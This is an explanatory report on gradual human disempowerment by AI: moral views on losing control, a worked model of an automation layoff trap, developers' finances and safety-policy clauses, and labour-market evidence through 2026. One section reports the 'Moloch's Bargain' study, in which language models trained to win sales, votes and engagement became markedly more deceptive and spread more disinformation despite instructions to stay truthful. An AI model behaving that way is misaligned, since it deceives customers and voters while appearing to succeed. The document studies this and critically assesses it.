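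Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), explains why self-government might matter more than ordinary comforts. Agency, he says, is "the capacity that lets us set and pursue every other value". A generation might happily trade control for comfort, but its grandchildren might want something else and have no means of getting it. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* raises a similar worry about permanently static societies. Even if governments gave everyone a good income, people would find it much harder to rise far above the position they were born into.

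People may also find it hard to stay comfortable without influence. Kulveit and colleagues point out that when people live on state payments instead of wages, they lose economic power over the state and it gains economic power over them. They imagine a world where virtual entertainment and mood-improving drugs are plentiful but people struggle to afford land and energy. Mowshowitz thinks humans would be unlikely to survive for long once AI controlled the future.

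Dependence doesn't always end badly. Young children have almost no power over their parents, but most are looked after because their parents love them. People might not need influence to stay comfortable if AI reliably cared about them in the same way. Kulveit's group doubt that institutions under competitive pressure would treat people so well. But they accept that some relative disempowerment is "not obviously bad in and of itself". They compare human culture under AI to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which produce more art and reach more people than ever while remaining marginal in the countries around them.

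### Which facts would change the verdict

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett assesses work on aligning AI with human wishes under three moral views. He finds that it is plausibly about neutral under total utilitarianism, and much more clearly good under a commitment to preserving the human species or a concern for people alive now or soon. The table applies these three views, and the view that self-government matters for its own sake, to a peaceful loss of control that leaves people well off.

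| What matters | Would it be a catastrophe? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing, whoever has it | Probably not, if AI systems have good lives | Evidence that AI feels nothing, or that a future run by people would contain far more wellbeing |
| The survival of the human species | Not while people survive | Evidence that people without influence would die out |
| People alive now or soon | Not if they live well | Evidence that their comfort would not last |
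| Self-government for its own sake | Yes, if the loss is permanent | Evidence that people could take control back, or never had real influence |

Someone who holds the last view could learn that every citizen's income was safe and still call the outcome a catastrophe. No discovery about AI would prove that person wrong, or prove that the human species matters more than other minds. Most of the other disagreements are about facts, but evidence on some of them, such as whether an AI feels anything, may be unavailable for a long time.

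That uncertainty is a reason to go slowly if the change can't be undone. Emre Kaplan argued to Barnett in 2024 that a two-percentage-point increase in the chance of an excellent future is worth far more than getting there ten years sooner. Barnett replied that the same reasoning would have delayed the industrial revolution. Yet he wants to extend AI's freedoms cautiously and in stages, because nobody has much experience of how such minds behave. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, would give AI most high-stakes decisions, but only once it is aligned, coherent and well tested. Firms and governments that replace people to keep up with their rivals may not wait for those tests.

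## Whether competition forces developers and firms to replace people

Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had predicted the spread of selfish AI without building an economic model. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) build one for part of the wider argument. They ask why firms would keep laying people off when every firm can see that the layoffs are losing it customers. Their answer is a demand externality, the sales that other firms lose when one firm's laid-off workers spend less.

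### One firm's saving and everyone's lost sales

Imagine ten identical firms whose workers are also among their customers. A person does each task for a wage w, and AI can do it for a lower cost c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. The worker who did it loses the wage, though a new job or benefits replace a fraction η of it. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on these firms' products. Each automated task therefore costs the ten firms, taken together, lost sales of

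ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Firms also have to fit AI into their operations, and this gets harder with each task they automate. A firm that automates a fraction *a* of its tasks spends (*k*/2)*a*² per task on integration, where *k* measures the difficulty.

All the firms charge the same price and share the market equally. With N firms, one firm's layoffs therefore cost it only ℓ/N in sales for each task it automates, and its rivals lose the rest. Compared with a world where nobody automates, the firm's profit per task changes by

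s × a − ℓ × (average a across all firms) − (k/2) × a²

If the firm automates slightly more, it gains s, loses ℓ/N and pays a further ka for integration. It stops when the costs catch up with the saving:

each firm's own choice: a = (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k

Firms that decided together would count the whole loss of sales:

joint choice: a = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

Suppose a task costs 1 in wages or 0.3 with AI, so automating it saves 0.7. Workers spend half their income with these firms, and new jobs or benefits replace 30% of lost wages, so each automated task reduces the firms' combined sales by ℓ = 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35. If k is 1, the firms would jointly choose to automate 35% of tasks. But if ten firms compete, each considers only its own tenth of the lost sales, or 0.035 per task, and automates 66.5% of its tasks.

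The joint choice would raise profit by about 0.061 per task, or 6.1% of the old wage. At 66.5% the gain is only about 0.012, so the owners lose four-fifths of the possible gain. Workers' total income, counting whatever replaces lost wages, also falls further, to 53% of its original level instead of 76% under the joint choice.

Much of the damage comes from the first few rivals. A monopoly would automate 35% of tasks, two firms would each automate 52.5%, and a very large number of small firms would each automate 70%, at which point the extra profit disappears.

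The next table uses the same numbers to show what a single firm earns by holding back at 35% or by automating 66.5%.

| This firm automates | The other nine automate | Change in this firm's profit per task |
|---|---|---|
| 66.5% | 35% | +0.111 |
| 35% | 35% | +0.061 |
| 66.5% | 66.5% | +0.012 |
| 35% | 66.5% | −0.038 |

The firm earns about 0.05 more per task by automating 66.5% of its tasks, whatever the other nine do. Foresight therefore doesn't help, and a promise to hold back wouldn't be believable unless somebody could enforce it. If five of the ten firms formed a pact to maximise their combined profit, they would still automate 52.5% of their tasks, and each member would gain by breaking the pact.

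Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, recognises this as Karl Marx's idea of coercive competition, in which rivals push a firm into doing what is rational for its own survival but bad for firms in general. In this example, though, holding back need not threaten a firm's survival. A firm that holds back alone sells as much as before but gives up profit worth about 5% of its old wage bill, which it could afford unless it were close to breaking even.

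The pressure is greater if AI also produces more per task than a person does, because an automating firm can then take customers from its rivals. Each firm automates further to gain market share, but they all expand equally, so no firm's share grows. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

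### How much depends on the assumptions

Competition doesn't explain all the automation in the model, since owners without rivals would still want some. If AI were easier to integrate (k = 0.3 instead of 1), ten rivals would automate everything, but so would a single owner of all ten firms. The most extreme version of the trap, in which every firm automates completely and loses money, happens only when AI is slightly cheaper than people. Suppose AI cost 0.8 and integration were free. Each firm would save 0.2 per task, but the firms together would lose 0.35 in sales, leaving every firm 0.15 worse off. As AI gets cheaper, it becomes more likely that owners would choose complete automation even without competition.

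Re-employment matters more than anything else to whether there is a trap at all:

| Share of lost wages replaced | Joint choice | Choice of each of ten rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 65% |
| 30% | 35% | 66.5% |
| 80% | 60% | 69% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 120% | 80% | 71% |

The rivals automate about two-thirds of tasks in every row, so what happens to displaced workers hardly affects how much firms automate, but it determines whether that amount is too much or too little. If the workers find equally good jobs, there is no excess automation. If they find better ones, firms automate too little, because each gets only a tenth of the extra sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think that most economies are in the upper rows, since workers displaced in past waves suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. They also accept that technological change has often led to better-paid work eventually.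 If Korinek and Suh are right that AI could take new jobs as soon as someone invents them, the replacement income would have to come mostly from benefits.

The assumption that workers spend half their income with these ten firms suits a broad sector such as retail much better than a single trade. Furniture makers' staff might spend 1% of their pay on furniture. At that share (λ = 0.01), ten furniture makers would automate 69.3% of tasks if they decided together and 69.9% if each decided alone. Their layoffs would still hurt other businesses, but an agreement among furniture makers would not address that harm.

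In the basic model, owners spend none of their income in the sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption and find that owners' spending narrows the gap without closing it. Their formula for profits paid out to workers can also give the size of this effect, since sales don't depend on who does the spending. Ten rivals would automate 66.5% of tasks if no profits were spent in the sector, 63.6% if half were, and 51.6% if 90% were. The gap closes completely only as the share approaches 100%.

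A figure of 100% would be absurd for one sector but is less strange for a whole economy, because profits that owners save usually pay for somebody else's spending. A shareholder's savings might finance a data centre, whose builders buy lunch and furniture. In a recession, savings may not get spent this way, because people save more and firms don't want to invest. So the trap is most plausible when displacement happens faster than the rest of the economy can adjust.

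Wages could also fall, which would make people cheaper to keep. If layoffs pushed the wage down from 1 to 0.6 while AI still cost 0.3, ten rivals would automate about 28% of tasks, and more people would have jobs, but at 40% less pay. The model also measures incomes in money. In its basic version, firms produce the same amount however much they automate, so when spending falls, prices fall too, and anyone whose income has held up can buy more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare understates what consumers gain from more productive AI.

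They have also become slightly more cautious about their main claim. In March 2026 they wrote that wage adjustment and the entry of new firms "cannot eliminate" the excess. They said basic income, retraining and several other remedies couldn't either, and that only a tax on automation could. By August, when Ganz quoted their abstract, they had dropped the word "only" and described their subject as "a transitioning economy". They still held that the other remedies couldn't eliminate the excess.

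The March abstract reads like a proof that competitive economies will automate too much unless governments tax automation. The August wording ties the problem to a transition period, a claim that is easier to defend but supports fewer conclusions about the long run.

Both versions of the model show firms automating too much, but neither shows people losing control. The owners decide how much to automate, a third of tasks stay with people even among ten rivals, and a government can still change the outcome. The model has no voters, armies or AI systems with aims of their own, and firms choose only once, so it can't show whether the result would be permanent. Owners would also earn more under a binding rule, so they have a reason to want one. In the earlier story of a parliament that tries to tax automation, the automated firms fight the tax. Using the model's numbers, they would collectively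 gain from the tax if the government returned the revenue to them, though not if it spent the money on displaced workers' wages.

### What developers need to sell

Developers have different incentives from the firms that use their AI to automate, because developers make money by selling it. Critics often argue that developers have spent so much on computing that only replacing workers could pay for it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to publish its finances before selling shares to the public in November 2026, so this argument can be checked against them.

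*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes that loss to an accounting change in the value of notes the company had issued, which rose with its share price, and puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at positive $3.9 billion. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second. A company growing this fast isn't in immediate trouble, but Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it earns.

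Published figures for those promises differ widely. Mowshowitz and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put them at roughly $800 billion. Scherer (2026), in *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn't Nigh*, gives nearly $1 trillion, while Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, describes a "$441 billion asterisk" on Anthropic's results. The figures may cover different obligations.

As an illustration, if $800 billion fell due evenly over five years, Anthropic would need $160 billion a year to pay it, more than twice its third-quarter revenue at an annual rate. That sum is still small compared with the world's wages. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic values the work of knowledge workers, people paid mainly to think and judge, at "more than $40 trillion" in 2025, and $160 billion is about 0.4% of that.

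Scherer thinks $40 trillion is far too high. His rough calculation starts with all US wages and salaries, about $12 trillion a year, and generously assigns two-thirds to knowledge workers. If the United States does about 43% of such work, the world total is less than $20 trillion. But this estimate only counts pay, and work can be worth more to an employer than its pay. Even on Scherer's figure, the commitments would take less than 1% of the total each year, so they don't require Anthropic to replace many office workers.

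They do require somebody to pay much more for AI. The investor Paul Kedrosky, whom Scherer quotes, sees only two ways to raise the money. AI can substitute for work that firms already pay for, or it can make workers productive enough to create more income to share. A developer might prefer substitution because it can be worth more to the firms buying the AI. For example, if an accountant costs her employer $100,000 a year, AI that replaces her is worth up to $100,000 to the firm, while AI that makes her 10% more productive is worth about $10,000.

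But a developer can charge the full $100,000 only if nobody else sells something similar for less. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist, told Fortune (2026) that AI that writes code could arguably be replacing human work "end-to-end", which would make the labour market its potential market. He thought specialised models built on cheap open systems could easily take much of that market from Anthropic. If they did, the firms that use AI would keep most of the savings, so competition between developers would make replacing people more attractive to those firms, though less profitable for developers.

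The filing doesn't make clear which of the two Anthropic is aiming for. Scherer takes the $40 trillion to mean that Anthropic believes its technology could do virtually all knowledge work, but in the passage he quotes, the company describes its near-term opportunity as making knowledge workers "meaningfully more productive". Neither the number nor the phrase is strong evidence, since companies write these documents to attract investors. Fortune recalls that Uber once valued its potential market at $6 trillion by counting travel in all the world's private cars and public transport, most of which still doesn't involve Uber.

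The evidence of an intention to automate is better for the work of developing AI itself. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to rivals if the plan fails. On this reading, Anthropic gives competition as its reason for automating. It would be automating the tasks of its own researchers, who are few and well paid, but success would make it easier to replace people everywhere else.

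### What developers promise if rivals don't

Anthropic is freer than most companies to put other aims before profit. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. Its founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the board. If such a company still feels it has to keep up, the pressure comes more from its rivals than from its shareholders.

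Anthropic tells investors in its S-1 filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Yet Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow the most advanced development unilaterally. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but wants the rest of the industry to adopt any further restraint at the same time as it does.

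Developers have written similar conditions into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened and judge that reducing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a looser clause. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that this would add little to the risk. It said it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

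Each clause is reasonable for one company, because a developer that holds back alone may lose its influence without making anyone safer. But if every developer has such a clause, the least careful one can lower everyone's standard. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's limits how far its own standard can fall, though not by much if the rival has hardly any safeguards.

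These conditions also suggest a different problem from the layoff trap. In that model, a firm would automate too much even if all the others held back, so an agreement would need enforcement. A developer that sincerely wants to slow down if everyone else does would keep an agreement willingly and would mainly need assurance that its rivals were keeping it too. Nobody can tell from a policy document whether a company is sincere, but if developers are, treaties and inspections are more likely to work among them than a pact against layoffs would be among retailers.

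Both policies dealt with dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, not with jobs. A developer could have complied fully with both while selling software that replaced all the clerks in a city.

### Training AI to win customers and voters

Competition can also change how AI behaves once it has taken over a job. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this by training language models to win over an audience. Moloch is a god associated with child sacrifice, and writers on AI use the name for competition that makes everyone give up something they value.

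The models competed to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media. Other language models played the customers, voters and readers and chose between competing messages. El and Zou used those choices to train the models that wrote the messages, then measured how often the trained models did harmful things that nobody had asked for.

| Task | Improvement | Change in harmful behaviour |
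|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The models did this even when their instructions told them to remain truthful. The 188.6% figure is a relative increase, so the absolute increase may be small. If two posts in every hundred had contained disinformation before training, about six would have afterwards. Still, a company that trained its sales agent this way would see the higher sales at once and might never check whether the agent had become more deceptive.

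This is useful support for Christiano's worry that training on a measurable goal damages the goals behind it. It is weaker evidence about real markets, because the simulated customers couldn't return a faulty product, warn their friends or sue. Suppose a shop sells £1 million of goods at a 20% margin. A 6.3% rise in sales adds £12,600 of profit, which one lawsuit could wipe out. A monopolist might also train its sales agent to maximise sales, so the harm comes from what the training rewards, and rivals only make that reward harder to give up. El and Zou's experiment included no human workers, so it didn't test whether competition leads firms to replace them.

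### What slows firms down

A firm has to answer for its AI's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sum was only about C$800, but in medicine or engineering a mistake can cost millions. If the expected cost of mistakes added 0.2 to the price of each AI task in the earlier example, ten rivals would automate 46.5% of tasks instead of 66.5%. Liability protects jobs less as AI becomes more reliable, and it becomes a reason to replace people once AI makes fewer mistakes than they do.

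Regulation can last longer, because it needn't depend on what AI can do. US rules require at least two pilots on an airliner, although autopilots have handled most of a typical flight for decades. Every US airline has to obey, so none falls behind the others by paying a second pilot. The rule will last only as long as passengers and politicians think a second pilot is worth the money.

Customers can also make it expensive to replace people. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive said that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service. The company kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had decided to cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI voice system, reversed the decision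 in 2025 and admitted that it had misjudged how many people it needed.

These reversals show that firms sometimes replace people too early, and that they can reverse the decision while trained staff are still available. They don't show that the next system will fail too, since both companies were using much weaker AI than firms can buy in late 2026. Klarna's case also shows that competition can favour keeping people, because a company that employs them can take business from one that doesn't if enough customers want to speak to a person. Whether competition pushes a firm towards automation or away from it depends on what its customers will pay for.

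Market power can either limit or encourage the replacement of people. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, a single firm leaves 65% of tasks to people, while ten competing firms leave only 33.5%. But a firm with no rivals can also ignore customers who want to speak to a person. A phone company in that position would lose few customers by closing its call centre.

Automating a task doesn't always displace a worker. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* raises the possibility that AI will take over many tasks within jobs but not the jobs themselves. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas instead assume that each automated task displaces one worker. If ten accountants each spend 60% of their time on work that AI can do, their firm could dismiss six and divide the remaining work among the other four. But if each accountant has clients who expect to deal with someone who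 knows their affairs, the firm might keep all ten and take on more clients. Its choice would depend partly on whether it could find more clients, so the same AI could lead to layoffs in a shrinking town but not in a growing one.

### Rivalry between countries

National rules don't stop a firm from losing sales to rivals abroad. Governments also have less reason to worry about lost demand when their firms export most of what they make. Laid-off workers at home were never those firms' main customers, so much of the lost spending falls on other countries, just as it falls on other firms when one firm among many lays off its workers.

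Armies have a stronger reason to automate than the lone firm in the worked example, because they risk losing a war, while the firm gave up 5% of its wage bill. But an army that automated its decisions badly might lose sooner than one that kept people in charge. Restraint would also be harder to check in armies than in companies, because a tax authority can demand a company's payroll and purchasing records, but nobody can demand those records for a government's armed forces.

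## Whether AI is displacing workers so far

Employment records up to the autumn of 2026 show that employers in the United States and France are hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do, but they don't show AI reducing the total number of jobs. Economists disagree about how large this drop in hiring is and how much of it AI has caused.

### Young workers on American payrolls

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together they had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much language models could do or speed up their tasks, then compares how employment in each group has changed since November 2022, when OpenAI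 released ChatGPT.

Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed group it rose by about 4%. But among workers aged 22–25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed jobs 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

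The 19% figure is a gap between employment in exposed jobs and in other jobs, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these young people are out of work. Suppose 1,000 young people work in each kind of job, and AI leads 100 of them to move from exposed jobs to other jobs. Exposed jobs now employ 900 and other jobs 1,100, a gap of 18%, yet everyone is still working. Moves like this may explain some of the real gap, but not all of it. Total employment of 22–25-year-olds at the ADP firms fell by about 2%, while employment of 35–40-year-olds rose by 11%.

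A large employment gap in one small group can also barely change the total. People aged 22–25 make up less than 10% of the ADP workforce, and about 57% of them had jobs exposed to AI in 2022. Even if AI caused the entire gap, the missing workers would amount to about 1% of all employees.

The gap in young people's employment opened because firms hired fewer of them into exposed jobs. Dismissals seem to account for little of it. Since 2022, young people in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave, and the decline was at least as large as in other jobs.

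Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of what people ask its Claude models to do, which distinguish requests to carry out a task from requests for help with one. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people used Claude to carry out tasks, and did not fall similarly where people mainly used it for help. This is some of the better evidence that AI is involved, since it is hard to see why high interest rates would produce the same pattern.

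The gap changed little when the researchers left out technology firms and computing jobs, or when they allowed for interest rates and remote work. It shrank much more when they allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation. Among firms with records going back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed group fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed, and adjusting for graduates halved this to 9 points. Among firms followed since 2021, the same adjustment cut the figure from 19 points to 6, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

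The payroll records can't show whether the smaller figures, which adjust for education, are closer to AI's effect. They are closer if the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared for work, because the adjustment removes that separate problem. But if AI is good at the formal knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others early in the pandemic, had lost that advantage by November 2022, and then lost about 17 points more. A return to normal after the pandemic should have ended in 2022, so it doesn't explain the later decline. But the earlier swing shows that employment in the two groups can diverge for reasons unrelated to generative AI.

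The ADP firms may not represent the whole country either. They are larger than average, and the fixed sample leaves out firms that started after January 2021. Between 2022 and 2024, the relative decline was 13.2 points at the ADP firms but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a government survey. The survey's margin of error runs from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of 1.1, so its sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Part of the explanation may be that large employers cut junior hiring more than small ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore call their results early, descriptive indicators and don't claim to have measured what AI caused.

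### Longer searches for work

Unemployment can rise without any increase in layoffs. If the flows in and out of unemployment are steady, the unemployment rate is approximately

unemployment rate = s ÷ (s + f)

where s is the share of employed people who become unemployed each month and f is the share of unemployed people who find work. If s is 1% and f is 25%, the rate is 3.8%. If f drops to 20%, the rate rises to 4.8%, although nobody is more likely to lose a job.

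Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations that are more exposed to AI, especially among young workers, according to *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. Kaymak finds that people in those occupations aren't leaving their jobs any faster, but they take longer to find new ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) also finds that job finding has fallen more for highly exposed workers than for others. These workers switch employers less, while their activities within the same job change more. This suggests that some employers are reorganising work around AI instead of cutting jobs.

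Firms are also advertising fewer of these jobs. Dodini and Smith, in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, analysed millions of online advertisements in Texas, comparing occupations within the same industry. By early 2025, a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could automate was associated with about 8% fewer postings. That is a big difference, since by their measure AI could automate only about 5% of a medical records technician's tasks. They estimate that AI reduced total online postings in Texas by 2.6% in 2025.

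But finding a job has also become harder for people whose work AI hardly affects. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) find in *Aggregate or Structural?* that workers less exposed to AI account for about half of the fall in the national job-finding rate since mid-2023. They call AI exposure an important but not dominant factor. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) shows that long-term unemployment makes up a larger share of unemployment than before the pandemic for most age and education groups. Something besides AI must be slowing hiring, and it could also be causing part of the slowdown in exposed jobs.

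Evidence on layoffs is more mixed. In *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) found no statewide surge in unemployment insurance claims from occupations exposed to AI up to May 2026. Claims did rise among college-educated workers in those occupations, and among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology. These increases could be early layoffs due to AI, but technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and had more people to let go. In the September 2026 update, the three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations fell by 4% on one measure of exposure and 9% on another.

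### Recent graduates in the summer of 2026

Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, worried that the graduates of 2026 might face the highest unemployment in years, even without a recession. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for such a rise in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22–25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education.

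Recent graduates' unemployment rate is normally almost two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, because new graduates are looking for work. Fairlie and Wu therefore compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They also checked whether unemployment had risen faster for recent graduates than for older graduates or young people without degrees. They found no spike and no statistically significant increase relative to either group.

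The official unemployment rate leaves out people who want a job but haven't looked for one in the past four weeks. Including them adds nearly two percentage points to recent graduates' rate, but Fairlie and Wu still found no significant rise in 2026. When they compared occupations, they found some evidence that unemployment was related to the availability of remote work. AI can also do many of the jobs that people can do from home, so it is hard to separate the effects of AI and remote work.

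### Hiring in France

*Generative AI*, which Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published with the Banque de France in October 2026, analyzes French hiring using administrative records of permanent contracts from January 2019 to March 2026. The researchers had a language model rate how well AI could do each occupation's tasks, taking into account the expertise, physical presence and human contact they required. Translators, interpreters and journalists were among the most exposed.

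Permanent hires of people aged 21–29 fell by 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI between November 2022 and March 2026, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. The fall in the exposed occupations amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year.

The French figure of 28% is a fall in the number of people starting jobs, while the American figure of 19% compares the number of people who have jobs, so the higher French figure does not by itself show a larger loss of employment. Departures of young people from permanent jobs in France also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. With hires down 28% and departures down 23%, a group of firms that used to hire 200 young people a year and lose 200 would hire 144 and lose 154, shrinking by only ten people a year.

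It is also unclear whether reduced hiring is causing staff to stay in their jobs or resulting from it. AI may be making firms reluctant to hire, which leaves existing staff with fewer jobs to move to. Or staff may be staying for another reason, such as worries about the economy, which leaves firms with fewer vacancies to fill. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

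### Why studies of the same period disagree

The studies count different people and compare them with different groups.

| Study | What it counts | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Employees aged 22–25 at a fixed set of firms | Young people in less exposed jobs |
| Kaymak | Unemployed people and how quickly they find work | People in less exposed occupations |
| Hyman and colleagues | Claims for unemployment insurance in California | Less exposed workers and the period before the pandemic |
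| Fairlie and Wu | Unemployed graduates aged 22–25 | Earlier summers, older graduates and young people without degrees |
| Bergeaud and colleagues | Permanent contracts that start or end, ages 21–29 | Young people in less exposed occupations |

Unemployment data can understate a fall in hiring. If accountancy firms in one city hire three fewer graduates than usual, one might take a job in a shop, another might go back to university and the third might keep looking. Unemployment would then rise by only one. If the third graduate has never had a job, she usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so she won't appear in the claims data. The Dallas Fed points out that unemployment rates by occupation can also leave her out, because they are based on a person's last job.

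Fairlie and Wu's main test could also hide an effect, because it averages over all recent graduates, including nurses and teachers. If AI raised unemployment by 4 points for half of them and didn't affect the rest, the average would rise by 2 points. A survey of 500 graduates in each of two summers could easily miss that, because with unemployment around 8%, the margin of error on the change would be about 3.4 points. Most of the gap in the ADP records had also opened by July 2025, so a comparison with the previous summer would capture only the last part of it. The survey results are good evidence against the sort of spike Fink feared, but weak evidence against a smaller or more gradual effect.

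Many studies start in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and this can make the decline look larger. According to the Richmond Fed, the monthly job-finding rate for workers with stable employment histories peaked that same month and had fallen by 13 percentage points by September 2025. Almost any hiring series that starts at such a high point will show a decline.

Results also depend on how researchers decide which jobs are exposed. EIG's *All Quiet on the AI Front* tried five measures of exposure on earlier data. Unemployment had risen significantly more for the most exposed workers under only two of them, and the difference was just 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. The ADP results depend less on the choice of measure, since the gap among young workers appeared with every one that Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried.

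Payroll data, job advertisements and French contracts all point to weaker hiring of young people in work exposed to AI. Flaws in the ADP sample are unlikely to explain all of this, but the three sources would also agree if something other than AI were discouraging firms from hiring junior office workers. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) attributes the largest share of young Americans' difficulties between April 2023 and December 2025 to a general fall in job openings, and a meaningful share to demand for AI-related jobs, particularly for graduates entering work. AI is probably reducing entry-level hiring in some occupations, but nobody has measured the size of the effect well.

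### What employers and workers say

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts American employers announce and the reasons they give. In 2025, employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of roughly 1.2 million announced cuts. A comparison in *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) implies that employers publicly attributed fewer than about 123,000 cuts to AI in the first nine months of 2026. American employers lay off or discharge around 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so this would be less than 1% of all layoffs and discharges over those nine months.

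Counts of layoffs attributed to AI can be too high because a company may tell investors that it is adopting AI rather than admit that its sales are poor. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) warns that companies sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies with other causes. The counts can also be too low because companies may avoid mentioning AI for fear of a backlash. They also leave out jobs that firms never advertise, an omission that matters most if AI mainly reduces hiring.

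The Federal Reserve also gathers reports from businesses around the country. In October 2026, these reports suggested that AI was starting to cause job losses in five of the Fed's twelve districts, according to *The Fed Just Found AI Is Starting to Cost Jobs* (Ehsan, 2026). Such reports can pick up a change before the official statistics do, but they don't show how many jobs are involved.

Workers report both losses and gains from AI. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,250 employed Americans in the summer of 2026. According to SmarterArticles, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, about 6% said they had taken a job that didn't exist before AI, and about 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement.

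Three per cent of American workers would be nearly five million people, about forty times as many as employers' announcements suggest. But the survey covered only people with jobs, so it missed anyone who had lost one to AI and not found another. This makes it especially unsuitable for studying whether displaced workers recover. Many people also can't tell why they lost a job. In a commercial survey of laid-off workers, 53% believed that AI or automation had contributed, but only 22% said their employer had confirmed it. When Gallup asked about the main reason for a layoff, 1% named AI or automation.

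### Workers' share of national income

Pay, unlike hiring, has grown faster than average in the US industries most exposed to AI. Between the autumn of 2022 and the Dallas Fed's study of wages, average weekly pay rose by 7.5% nationally, 8.5% in those industries and 16.7% in computer systems design, the Dallas Express reports. The study's author argued that if AI were simply automating jobs, wages should have fallen along with employment.

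However, average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose a firm employs seven senior staff on $100,000 and three juniors on $50,000. If one junior leaves and the firm doesn't replace them, its average pay rises from $85,000 to about $88,900. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly avoid this problem by following people who stayed at the same firm. After adjusting for inflation, these workers' base pay grew slightly more slowly in jobs exposed to AI. Among young recruits, starting pay had no clear link with exposure. Neither result suggests that AI has affected wages much so far.

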